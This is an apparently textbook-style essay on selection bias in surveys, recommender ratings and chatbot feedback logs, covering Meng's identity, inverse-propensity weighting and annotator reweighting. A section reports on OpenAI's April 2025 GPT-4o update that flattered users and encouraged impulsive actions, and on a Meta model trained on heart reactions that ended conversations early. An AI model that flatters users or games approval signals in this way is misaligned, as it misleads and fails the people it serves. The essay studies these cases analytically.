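The sample doesn't have to be large to be useful. For a win rate near 50%, 2,500 independent comparisons give a standard error of one point. The weighted HelpSteer example, with 10,000 comparisons, had a smaller standard error of 0.61 points, but a bias of more than 0.8 points would give the weighted estimate the larger mean squared error, since 0.61² + 0.8² is about 1. The 2024 polls had a bias of 2.7 points on the margin, equivalent to about 1.35 points on one candidate's share, which is well above 0.8.

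A developer can also use a traffic sample to locate the error, because they see the label of every sampled prompt and can estimate $m_h$ for each cell directly. The 2020 task force couldn't do this because it knew the total vote in each county but not the vote within each party. If coding were 5% of traffic, a simple random sample of 2,500 prompts would contain only about 125 coding prompts, and the coding estimate would have a standard error of 4.5 points. Drawing 500 prompts at random from each of five classes reduces this to about 2.2 points per class, small enough to detect the ten-point gap in the coding example. The developer can then weight the five averages by their traffic shares to recover the overall figure.

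Such a sample excludes users who have refused to let the company use their conversations, and hired judges don't know why a user asked. It will therefore reveal errors due to difficulty more reliably than errors due to the student and the engineer wanting different answers.

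## The US vaccination surveys of 2021

Most election polls sample about a thousand people, which leaves open whether a far larger sample would be more accurate. In 2021, two surveys of American adults were large enough to test this, and their vaccination estimates could be checked against official counts.

Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group ran a survey with Facebook that collected about 250,000 responses a week from the site's users. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 responses every two weeks. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared both surveys with a panel of about 1,000 people that the pollster Ipsos ran for the news site Axios, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*. Their benchmark was the count of first doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

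| | Delphi-Facebook | Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses per wave | 250,000 | 75,000 | 1,000 |
| Weighting variables | Age, gender, state, other attributes chosen by Facebook | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | Age, gender, race, education, region, metropolitan status, income, party in some waves |
| Kish's design effect | 1.4–1.5 | 4.4–4.8 | 1.1–1.2 |
| Kish's effective sample size | about 170,000 | about 16,000 | about 870 |
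| Overestimate, mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |
| Effective sample size, counting bias | 8 | 12 | 140 |

Unlike Kish's figure, the last row also accounts for bias. It gives the size of a simple random sample whose typical error would equal the observed error, calculated by dividing the outcome's variance by the squared error. About 60% of adults had received a first dose by mid-May, so the variance was 0.24 and the sample size is 0.24/0.17², or about 8. Bradley and colleagues likewise put Delphi-Facebook's figure below 10 in April. Late reports make the CDC's counts slightly uncertain, but even if the counts were off by 5%, Delphi-Facebook's estimate would still be 14 to 20 points too high.

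The figure of 140 for Axios-Ipsos is less reliable, because chance causes much of a small survey's error in any one wave. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 859 between February and May. The 95% confidence intervals from Axios-Ipsos contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while those from Delphi-Facebook were too narrow to have any real chance of containing it.

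Small surveys can also be badly wrong. Bradley and colleagues checked three other online polls, and two missed the benchmark. In India, Yang and colleagues found that a telephone survey of 2,700 people a week overstated vaccination by 14 points on average, though the Facebook survey there overstated it by 37.

### What the weights missed

Delphi-Facebook did not weight by education or race. In late March, only 21% of its weighted sample had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of adults. In Household Pulse's data, 39% of people with no education beyond high school had received a vaccine, as had 67% of people with postgraduate education. At those rates, correcting the education mix would lower Delphi-Facebook's estimate by about three points, but the estimate was roughly 11 points too high.

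Household Pulse weighted by education and race, but its vaccination estimate was still off by 14 percentage points in May. This suggests that respondents were unrepresentative within the weighting cells, or that the survey could not reach some people at all. It contacted only households for which the Census Bureau had an email address or mobile number, about 81% of its address list.

Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave by age and gender alone to approximate Delphi-Facebook's weights. This raised the wave's error from one percentage point to two, while Delphi-Facebook's error was 11. Most of the difference between the surveys therefore came from who answered. Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets to people without internet access. Only 21 of the 995 respondents in that wave came from this offline group, but their vaccination rate was 24 points lower than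 that of the other respondents. Leaving them out would have raised the estimate by half a point.

### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the error of an unweighted average. Take a population of $N$ people, of whom a fraction $f=n/N$ end up in the data. Let $R$ be 1 for people in the data and 0 for everyone else, and let $y$ be the outcome. With $E$ for an average over the whole population, the data's average is $E(Ry)/E(R)$, so its error is

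$$\bar y_n-\bar y_N=\frac{E(Ry)-E(R)\,E(y)}{E(R)}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,y)}{f}.$$

A covariance is a correlation $\rho$ times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, and dividing by $f$ gives

$$\bar y_n-\bar y_N=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma.$$

The first factor is the correlation between being recorded and the outcome, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. The second depends on how much of the population the data include, and the third is the outcome's standard deviation. Setting the squared error equal to $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$ gives the effective sample size that counts bias:

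$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}.$$

Random sampling keeps the correlation $\rho$ at around $1/\sqrt N$, which is below 0.0001 for the 137 million Americans who voted in 2016, but self-selection doesn't limit it this way. Meng shows that with a correlation of 0.005, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, give an estimate about as accurate as one from 400 randomly sampled voters.

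An analyst can't calculate $\rho$ from the dataset alone, because $R$ is 1 for every record in it. The vaccination surveys were unusual because analysts could compare their results with an outside count.

The identity also assumes that recorded answers are true. *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021) gives the example of an interviewer so intimidating that everyone claims to be vaccinated. The identity would then give a large correlation even with a perfect random sample. The paper suggests question wording might explain part of the gap between the surveys. Axios-Ipsos asked whether people knew anyone who had received the vaccine, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one option, which may have made it easier to admit to being unvaccinated.

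### A log of a million ratings

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million responses in a month, and users would call 80% of them good if asked. Users rate 0.94% of the responses they like and 1.25% of those they dislike. The log then contains about 750,000 good ratings and 250,000 bad ones, so measured satisfaction is 75%.

Here $f$ is 0.01 and $\sigma$ is 0.4, so an error of −5 points implies a correlation of −0.0126:

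$$-0.0126\times\sqrt{99}\times 0.4\approx-0.05.$$

The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 75% plus or minus 0.08 percentage points, but the true figure is more than 100 standard errors away. The million ratings have an effective sample size of 64.

If the chatbot's traffic grew tenfold and users behaved as before, the log would hold ten million ratings. The interval would shrink to plus or minus 0.03 points but stay centred on 75%, and the effective sample size would still be 64. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because the extra data make an analyst more confident in the same wrong answer.

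Persuading more users to rate responses may not help either. If both rating rates doubled, the log would still show 75%. The second factor in the identity would shrink, but the correlation would grow to about 0.018 and cancel the gain. The error falls only if the ratio of the two rates moves closer to 1.

Meng's identity also covers weighted averages. Kish's effective sample size replaces $n$, and the correlation is now between the outcome and each record's weight, which is zero for records outside the data. With the design effect of 2.03 from the earlier invented dataset, this correlation has to fall by about 30% to keep the error the same. Weights assigned at random would lower it by that much without removing any bias, so a smaller correlation after weighting does not by itself show that the weights helped. In the log, weighting by prompt type would still leave the error caused by unhappy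 users rating more often within each type.

### What the Delphi survey was built to measure

Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped run the Delphi survey, agreed that it overestimated vaccination. But they had designed it to spot sudden rises in COVID symptoms in particular cities and counties. That takes tens of thousands of responses a day and can work despite a steady bias.

Their reply addressed a draft that put the survey's effective sample size at 20. They pointed out that 20 people could not rank 50 states, and simulated how many random respondents it would take to rank states by vaccination as accurately as their survey did. In the simulation, it took nearly 4,000 for 27 March and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer.

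They also showed that the error could grow even if who responded stayed the same. In their model, half the population is twice as likely as the other half to be vaccinated and four times as likely to answer, so the survey's estimate is always 1.2 times the true rate. If vaccination rises from 30% to 60%, the estimate rises from 36% to 72%, and the error doubles from 6 to 12 points.

The same model supports one of Bradley and colleagues' objections, that the survey overstated changes as well as levels, and the real data look much like the model's. By Yang and colleagues' figures, the official vaccination rate rose from 16% to 62% between early February and mid-May, while the survey's estimate rose from 21% to 77%, so the survey overstated the rise by about a fifth. Bradley and colleagues add that the Delphi team had itself published estimates of the vaccination level.

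Still, a fifth of one week's change is less than a percentage point. Yang and colleagues calculated a median effective sample size of 15 for the vaccination level, but about 10,100 for the weekly change and 2,000 for the gap between women and men. The survey put that gap at 5 points when it was really 7, so an estimate with a large effective sample size can still have a sizeable relative error.

Feedback logs have similar strengths. If true satisfaction in the chatbot example rose from 80% to 90%, the log would rise from 75% to about 87%, showing the improvement but exaggerating it by two points. This holds only while users' rating habits stay the same. If a new design led satisfied and dissatisfied users to rate equally often, the log would rise from 75% to 80% with no improvement in the responses.

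### 60,000 people in the Cooperative Election Study

The Cooperative Election Study is a US academic survey of 60,000 adults. Its respondents are members of the pollster YouGov's panel, each chosen to resemble one person in a target sample of the adult population. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied Meng's identity to the survey's 2024 data on Donald Trump's vote share. State samples ranged from 85 people in Vermont, with an effective size of 12, to 4,222 in Texas, with an effective size of 19. The effective size was between 12 and 22 in every state except West Virginia, where it was 27.

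These figures make the survey look worse than it was. They come from matched samples before weighting and compare the answers of all adults, including non-voters, with the result among voters. About 13% of respondents chose another candidate, said they wouldn't vote or were unsure. If none of those people voted, a candidate who won half the vote would get about 43% even in a perfect sample.

Chooi also gives results for validated voters, people whom official records show to have voted:

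| | All respondents | Validated voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation, Trump | −0.0044 | −0.0030 |
| Typical error by state, Trump | 13 points | 12 points |
| Average correlation, Harris | about 0 | 0.0013 |
| Typical error by state, Harris | 5 points | 7 points |

Removing non-voters cuts the correlation for Trump by a third but the typical error in his estimate by only one point, because the sample is also smaller. It makes the estimate for Harris worse, which suggests that counting non-voters had masked an excess of her supporters. Chooi reports no effective sample sizes for validated voters, but a random sample of about 17 voters would also have a typical error of 12 points. Most of the error therefore remains in this fairer comparison, which still uses unweighted data. The study's final weights use the 2024 result, so they can't show what weighting would have achieved before the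 election.

The largest state samples were again the most misleading. Among validated voters, the estimates for Trump in California and Texas were more than ten standard errors from the actual result, while those in Vermont and Wyoming were within two. Chooi calculates that an effective sample size of 1,000 in Pennsylvania would take about 130,000 respondents instead of 2,503. That calculation holds only if the correlation stays the same as the sample grows, and the chatbot example shows that it may not.

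### Correcting a log with an earlier random sample

To estimate the bias, Chooi assumed that the average correlation from 2016 would hold in 2024, then subtracted the error it implied. This correction used only information available before the vote and reduced the typical error for Trump from 13 points to 5. It worked because the bias was similar in both elections, and Chooi warns that this may not be true in future.

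A developer could do the same by asking a random sample of users for ratings in one month and comparing their answers with the log. In the chatbot example, the sample would show that true satisfaction is 80% when the log reads 75%. Adding five points to every later reading would be a mistake because the error changes with the true rate. When true satisfaction is 90%, the log reads 87.1%, and adding five points gives 92.1%.

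Satisfied users rate responses three-quarters as often as dissatisfied users do, so the log's ratio of good to bad ratings is three-quarters of the true ratio. Multiplying the logged ratio by 4/3 corrects the share of good ratings from 87.1% to 90%, as long as users' rating habits don't change. The correction is only as precise as the random sample used to estimate it. With 2,500 random answers, the estimate of 80% has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, which a larger log would not reduce.

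## Self-selected ratings from Yahoo Music and ChatGPT

Correcting the chatbot's log required a random sample of ratings. Companies seldom publish these, but Yahoo released one for songs. In 2006, researchers asked listeners to rate randomly chosen songs, and anyone can compare those ratings with the ones the listeners had chosen to give. *Identifiable Deep Latent Variable Models for MNAR Data* (2026) still uses them to test methods for handling ratings that are missing for reasons related to their value.

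### Chosen songs and random songs

LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, let listeners give the current song one to five stars and used the ratings to decide what to play next. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) describes a study in which LaunchCast users each rated ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000. It focuses on 5,400 participants who had already given at least ten ratings in normal use.

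Among songs that listeners chose to rate, one star was the most common rating, followed by five stars, according to *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024). But among randomly selected songs, each additional star was rarer than the one before, and very few songs got a high rating.

The two sets of ratings differed because of which songs people rated, not because listeners became harsher during the study. About 1,700 pairs of listener and song appeared in both sets, and the two ratings for each pair mostly agreed.

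About 65% of participants said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. 94% said they rated songs they loved "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. *Recommender Systems* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2011) explains that listeners could control the station only by rating songs, so they had little reason to rate one that was merely tolerable. The station also learned to play what people liked, so they seldom heard songs they would have hated.

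Both effects influence the chance that a rating is recorded. Marlin and colleagues estimated this chance at 1.4% for a song the listener would give one star and 22.5% for one they would give five. Statisticians call such data missing not at random. This is the most direct form of selection within cells, because the opinion being measured affects whether it is recorded. Weighting listeners by age or songs by genre would leave most of this selection uncorrected.

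### Inverse-propensity weighting

If an analyst knows each rating's chance of reaching the log, called its propensity, weights can undo the selection. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, set out the method for recommender systems. Let $N$ be the number of possible pairs of listener and song, $p_i$ the propensity of pair $i$, and $z_i$ the quantity to average, such as the rating or the error of a prediction. The inverse-propensity estimate is

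$$\hat z_{\text{IPS}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\text{ in the log}}\frac{z_i}{p_i}.$$

A pair with a propensity of 5% enters the log one time in twenty and has a weight of 20 when it does. Its expected contribution is $p_i\times z_i/p_i=z_i$, so the estimate is right on average. Every propensity must be above zero for this to work, which is the coverage condition again.

The next table applies the Yahoo propensities to 100,000 pairs. The true opinions in the second column are invented, but they produce a log with the same general shape as the real one.

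| Stars | Pairs with this opinion | Propensity | Ratings in the log | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 1.4% | 700 | 71 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 1.1% | 275 | 91 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 2.7% | 405 | 37 |
| 4 | 7,000 | 6.3% | 441 | 16 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 22.5% | 675 | 4.4 |

The 2,496 ratings in the log average 3.05 stars, but the average over all pairs is 1.88. Multiplying each count by its weight restores the second column and therefore the true average.

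In a real log the counts vary by chance, so the weights don't add up to exactly $N$. The self-normalised form divides by their actual total:

$$\hat z_{\text{SNIPS}}=\frac{\sum_{i\text{ in the log}} z_i/p_i}{\sum_{i\text{ in the log}} 1/p_i}.$$

If the log contains too many ratings with large weights by chance, the top and bottom of this fraction both rise, and much of the error cancels out. In the example, the standard error falls from 0.044 stars to 0.020. The fraction has a small bias, which Schnabel and colleagues found negligible in their tests.

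The harder part is finding the propensities. For Yahoo, Schnabel and colleagues assumed that the propensity depends only on the rating $r$ and used Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{in log}\mid r)=\frac{P(r\mid\text{in log})\;P(\text{in log})}{P(r)}.$$

An analyst can count both terms in the numerator. In the example, one-star ratings are 28% of the log, and the log contains 2.5% of all pairs. The denominator is the share of all pairs that would get one star, and estimating it requires a random sample. If that share is 50%, the propensity is 0.28 × 0.025 / 0.50, or 1.4%.

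Weights built this way are post-stratification weights with the rating itself as the cell. The weighted log has the same average rating as the random sample, so the weights are redundant for estimating that average. The log helps with more detailed questions, such as which listeners like which songs, because a small random sample has too little data to answer them.

### Results on songs and coats

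Schnabel and colleagues first tested the weights on film ratings that they had filled in artificially, so they knew every rating and every propensity. One set of predictions gave five stars to some one-star films. Another gave five stars to the same number of four-star films, a smaller error. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. The estimates from the unweighted log were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look far better because the log contained few one-star ratings. With weighting, the estimates matched the true errors for both sets.

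They then trained models on ratings that people had chosen to give and tested them on randomly chosen items. For Yahoo, they used 5% of the random ratings to estimate propensities and tested on the rest. Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, put the number of random ratings at 54,000, so 5% is about 2,700.

The other dataset, Coat, came from 290 online workers who browsed a simulated shop for the coat they most wanted to buy. Each rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 picked at random. A logistic regression estimated the propensities from traits of the workers and the coats, such as age group and colour, without using the random ratings.

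| Dataset | Average error, unweighted | Average error, weighted | Squared error, unweighted | Squared error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 1.154 | 0.810 | 1.891 | 0.989 |
| Coat | 0.920 | 0.860 | 1.202 | 1.093 |

Weighting reduced the average error by 30% for songs but only 7% for coats. One likely reason is that workers looked at coats they liked for reasons the recorded traits did not capture, and the regression could not correct for this. Selection may also have been weaker in the coat data, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the random sample.

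Marlin's team provides a cleaner comparison. They used 400 listeners' ratings of randomly chosen songs to help estimate the propensities. With those estimates, a model that accounted for the missing ratings had an average error of 0.71 stars, against 1.21 for one that ignored them. When the model had to learn the propensities along with everything else, it still beat the simpler model, but its error was far above 0.71. It tended to treat almost all the missing ratings as two stars, because ratings of songs the listeners had chosen themselves could not rule that out alone.

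Testing on self-selected ratings can hide the benefit of correcting for self-selection. Marlin and Zemel found that models with a correction predicted ratings of random songs better than the same models without it, but did worse on songs that listeners had chosen to rate. A chatbot team that tests reward models on held-out thumbs data, which is also self-selected, could reject the better model.

Even in Yahoo's random sample, only the songs were chosen at random. The listeners were volunteers who had clicked a link to join the study, so the sample couldn't show what less engaged listeners thought.

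### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot companies also collect ratings through buttons that users can ignore. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to a ChatGPT model. In training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thought the thumbs data had probably added to the flattery, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

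An extra reward signal can make a flattering answer score higher than a frank one. Suppose the primary signal scores the frank answer 0.2 points higher, and the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer scores 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06 points higher overall. At 30%, it scores 0.01 points lower. These percentages are weights on reward signals. Changing the mix of prompts behind the thumbs data would not help if flattery earned better ratings for every kind of prompt.

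In its explanation, OpenAI is clear that it added the thumbs signal, that the model became more sycophantic, and that the usual checks did not stop the release. Offline tests looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

The role of the thumbs data is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the thumbs signal while keeping the other changes. It also did not report how many users clicked or on which prompts. So there is no evidence here that unrepresentative prompts caused the flattery. The ratings came from ChatGPT's own users, whose prompts were probably closer to its traffic than a data vendor's would be. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised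 to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Both points concern what the company measured rather than whose prompts it used.

### Few users click

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can mislead even when they match the mix of traffic, partly because so few people give them. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), users of the coding assistant Cider Chat rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, over nine weeks. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's assistant received a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji.

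Such low rates make even large experiments imprecise. Han and colleagues tested new models on at least a million prompts each, which gives only about 1,000 reactions per model. One model raised the reaction rate by 9.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%.

The reactions also clustered in a few uses, including companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Post-stratification by use can correct for this clustering, but not for selection within each use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs data from Anthropic's Claude, warns that the people who click are self-selected and that rates in the data are not comparable with those in general traffic.

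### Clicking depends on the answer

The direction of the bias differs between products. About three quarters of the ratings in the Claude data from October and November 2024 were positive. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system where only 34% were positive, although its estimated true quality was 83%. Typed reactions also lean negative. In a sample of 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, *WildReward* (2026) found that 17% of users' follow-up messages contained negative feedback and about 82% contained no explicit feedback. LaunchCast gave its listeners a strong reason to rate songs they loved, while satisfied chatbot users have little to gain from saying they are satisfied.

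How much this matters for training depends on what makes people click. As in the chatbot's log, the odds of a positive rating are the true odds of satisfaction multiplied by $a/b$, where $a$ is the rate at which satisfied users click thumbs-up and $b$ is the rate at which dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. If $a/b$ is constant, all the odds change by the same factor and the ranking of responses stays correct. Han and colleagues relied on a similar uniform change when they raised Love reactions from 0.1% to 10% of their training examples, which multiplied the odds of a reaction by about 111 for every response.

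If $a/b$ varies only with the prompt, two responses to the same prompt still rank correctly, but responses to different prompts may not. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports this variation in Meta's social chat characters. The ratio of positive to negative labels differed so much between uses, such as romantic role play and image generation, that a reward model could predict it from the type of request without judging the answer.

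The worst case is when $a/b$ depends on the response. Nie and colleagues saw that users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did give one to the final answer it led to. Suppose clarifying questions and final answers each satisfy 80% of users. Satisfied users rate 0.2% of clarifying questions and 1% of final answers, while dissatisfied users rate 1% of both. Then 44% of the ratings for clarifying questions are positive, compared with 80% for final answers. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to score clarifying questions lower. Weighting prompts can't correct this, because both responses to a prompt get the same weight.

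Inverse-propensity weights could correct for self-selection if the team knew the click rates for each kind of response. Morandi and Viswanathan tested how much knowing these rates helps by simulating clicks on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4's scores as a proxy for true satisfaction. The plain average of the clicks was off by 25 to 43 points. Models that grouped prompts by topic but used only weak assumptions about click rates were off by 22 to 33 points. Adding rough information about those rates reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points.

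They suggest that a company can get this information from its own feedback counts. That seems too optimistic, since the counts reflect satisfaction as well as click rates. A log with 34% positive ratings could come from a system that satisfies 34% of its users, if everyone is equally likely to click. It could equally come from one that satisfies 83%, if dissatisfied users click 9.5 times as often. Requesting ratings at random would distinguish these cases, but only to the extent that users respond.

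### When approval is the wrong measure

If every user rated every response, the data would have no selection bias, and the correlation in Meng's identity would be zero. Training on these ratings could still produce a worse model, because people sometimes approve of answers that don't serve them well.

The Love experiment comes close to testing this. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict Love reactions in real traffic, and its average scores tracked the actual reaction rates of ten chat models with a correlation of 0.95. They then trained chat models on this reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety:

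| Weight on the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tend to react at the end of a pleasant conversation. The model with the largest Love weight began saying goodbye to users who had not finished. The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The drop in helpfulness was measured with another reward model, so its size is uncertain, but the repeated goodbyes are hard to defend as an improvement.

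Nie and colleagues had similar trouble even though they controlled their mix of prompts by sampling conversations to match traffic or preset shares. They concluded that models trained on thumbs ratings and similar signals were unsuitable as direct rewards. Among other faults, the models preferred the flattery that is common at the end of chats. They kept the thumbs-up model's score only as one of several for choosing among sampled responses.

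Reweighting the ratings cannot fix this, because weights change how much each rating counts, not what it measures. A developer needs another measure, such as whether the answer was correct or whether the user was still satisfied a month later. Replacing users with an automated judge has its own drawback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), language models revised answers with or without seeing the user's feedback. Revisions that used the feedback fixed the user's complaint more often, but in most settings the automated judge preferred revisions made without it.

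Weights may still help if people reward unwarranted agreement only on certain prompts. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of pairwise choices rather than thumbs ratings. They measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right, so the data only weakly support the idea that models generally learn flattery from human feedback.

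Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest auditing and reweighting such data by whether the user's claim is valid. The effect would depend on the dataset. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, so giving those prompts more weight would train a model to agree slightly less. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was 23.4 points, so the same weights would train it to agree more.

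## Correcting the mix of annotators in the PAIR experiment

Thumbs ratings come from the users who choose to click. Paid annotators are self-selected too, because only some people take jobs labeling or comparing examples. In *Position*, Eckman and colleagues suggested that survey weights on annotators might improve trained models, and several of the same researchers tested the idea in 2025. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, by Eckman, Ma and colleagues, describes Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), which post-stratifies the annotators, then copies labels from the groups that the data underrepresent.

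### Four datasets from the same tweets

The experiment starts from 3,000 tweets that people had labelled for offensive language and for hate speech. For each tweet, the team took 12 real labels and called the share that said yes $p$. It then simulated two types of annotator, each half of the population. Type A says yes less often than the original annotators, and type B says yes more often:

$$p_A=\max(p-\beta,\,0),\qquad p_B=\min(p+\beta,\,1).$$

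The bias $\beta$ ran from 0.05 to 0.30. At 0.30, a tweet that split the original annotators evenly gets a yes from 20% of type A and 80% of type B. For each bias value, the team built four datasets:

| Dataset | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, 9 labels | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, 12 labels | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted by PAIR | 6 | 3, plus a copy of each |

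The third dataset has as many labels as the first, so if a model trained on it also does badly, a shortage of labels can't be the reason.

The team trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to predict the labels. They used 2,000 tweets for training, 500 for tuning and 500 for testing, and averaged the results over five random seeds. They split the data by tweet, so a label and its copy were always in the same set.

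### Copying labels instead of weighting them

In the nine-label dataset, type A supplies 2/3 of the labels but makes up 1/2 of the population, so its weight is 0.75. Type B supplies 1/3 of the labels and makes up the other 1/2 of the population, so its weight is 1.5. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so the team multiplied both by 4/3 to get 1 and 2. Each type B label therefore needs one extra copy.

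Including a label twice has the same effect on the total loss as giving it a weight of 2. But copying only works with whole numbers. If the pool were 60% type A and 40% type B, the weights would be 0.83 and 1.25. Both round to 1, which would leave the imbalance unchanged. Two copies of every A label and three of every B label would balance the two types exactly but make the dataset 2.4 times as large. Applying the weights directly in the loss avoids the rounding. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) does this for machine-written ratings, giving more weight to those that stand in for underrepresented groups.

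Copies add no information. Kish's formula gives a design effect of

$$D=\frac{(1/2)^2}{2/3}+\frac{(1/2)^2}{1/3}=0.375+0.75=1.125,$$

so the nine real labels have an effective sample size of 8. The adjusted dataset lists 12 labels per tweet, but they are only as precise as about 8 labels from an evenly mixed pool. An analyst who counted them as 12 would report a standard error 18% too small.

### Better averages for offensive language

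When $p$ is not close to 0 or 1, the labels average $p-\beta/3$ in the unbalanced dataset with nine labels per tweet and $p-\beta/2$ in the one with 12. At the largest bias, they are 10 and 15 percentage points too low. The models learned this error, which Eckman and colleagues measured as the gap between a model's average predicted probability over all test tweets and the average share of annotators who said yes. For offensive language, the gap grew with the bias when the model was trained on either unbalanced dataset. When it was trained on the adjusted data, the gap did not grow and stayed close to the gap for the representative data.

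The F1 score, which measures the accuracy of yes/no predictions, fell as the bias increased but hardly differed between the four datasets. This is to be expected, because a shift of at most 15 points can only change the yes/no prediction for tweets near the 50% line. If a tweet's true share is 80% and the model predicts 65%, the prediction is still yes.

The paper originally described its calibration measure as the average error on each tweet. After a reader, Narjes Tahaei, noticed that the calculation compared the two overall averages instead, the team corrected the name and formula. The difference matters because a model that predicts 60% for a tweet at 40% and 40% for a tweet at 60% has no gap in its averages but is 20 points wrong on both tweets. When the team calculated the error per tweet, it rose with the bias and followed the pattern of the F1 scores, not the averages. So PAIR corrected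 the model's overall rate of calling tweets offensive, but there is little sign it improved the predictions for individual tweets.

### No improvement for hate speech

For hate speech, the adjusted data improved neither calibration nor F1. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the fact that only 16.7% of the original labels were positive, which left few positive labels to reweight.

The simulation's floor at zero may also have contributed. If none of the original annotators called a tweet hate speech and the bias is 0.30, type A's chance of saying yes stays at zero and type B's is 30%. Balanced labels then average 15%, while the two unbalanced datasets average 10% and 7.5%. The paper's formula compares predictions with $p$, which is zero here. If the team did use the original shares, the unbalanced data would look better calibrated even though they misrepresent the simulated population.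 This would fit the odd result that, for biases from 0.10 to 0.20, the representative data gave the largest average gap of the four datasets. It would not explain why the adjusted data also did better than the representative data.

The team repeated the experiment on difficult tweets, where 40% to 60% of the original annotators had said yes. The adjusted data then did about as well as the representative data for both kinds of label, and better than the unbalanced data on calibration. This is encouraging, but it can't distinguish between the two explanations, since positive labels are common among these tweets and none of them reaches the floor. The sets were also small, with 267 tweets for offensive language and 360 for hate speech. Throughout the experiment, the team drew each dataset only once per bias value, so the variation across the five seeds comes from training and doesn't include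 variation in the labels.

### What the simulation takes for granted

PAIR worked with perfect knowledge of each annotator's type, and within a type everyone was interchangeable. Neither holds for real annotators.

Suppose the type B people who accept annotation work are milder than the rest and raise $p$ by only $\beta/2$. The labels in the nine-label dataset are then too low by $\beta/2$, and weighting reduces the error to $\beta/4$. At the largest bias, the adjusted data would still be off by 7.5 points.

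Correction works less well when the company doesn't know each annotator's type. It can't ask people whether they are type B, so it would weight on something it can record, such as gender. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men are type B, and half of all type B people refuse the work. Type B then makes up a third of the pool, as in the nine-label dataset, and women make up 47%. Weighting women back to 50% raises type B's share from 33.3% to only 33.9%, when it should be 50%. If the company had instead hired too few women, regardless of type, the same weights would have corrected the mix completely. Demographic weights therefore work poorly when attitudes, rather than demographics, determine who takes part. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias.

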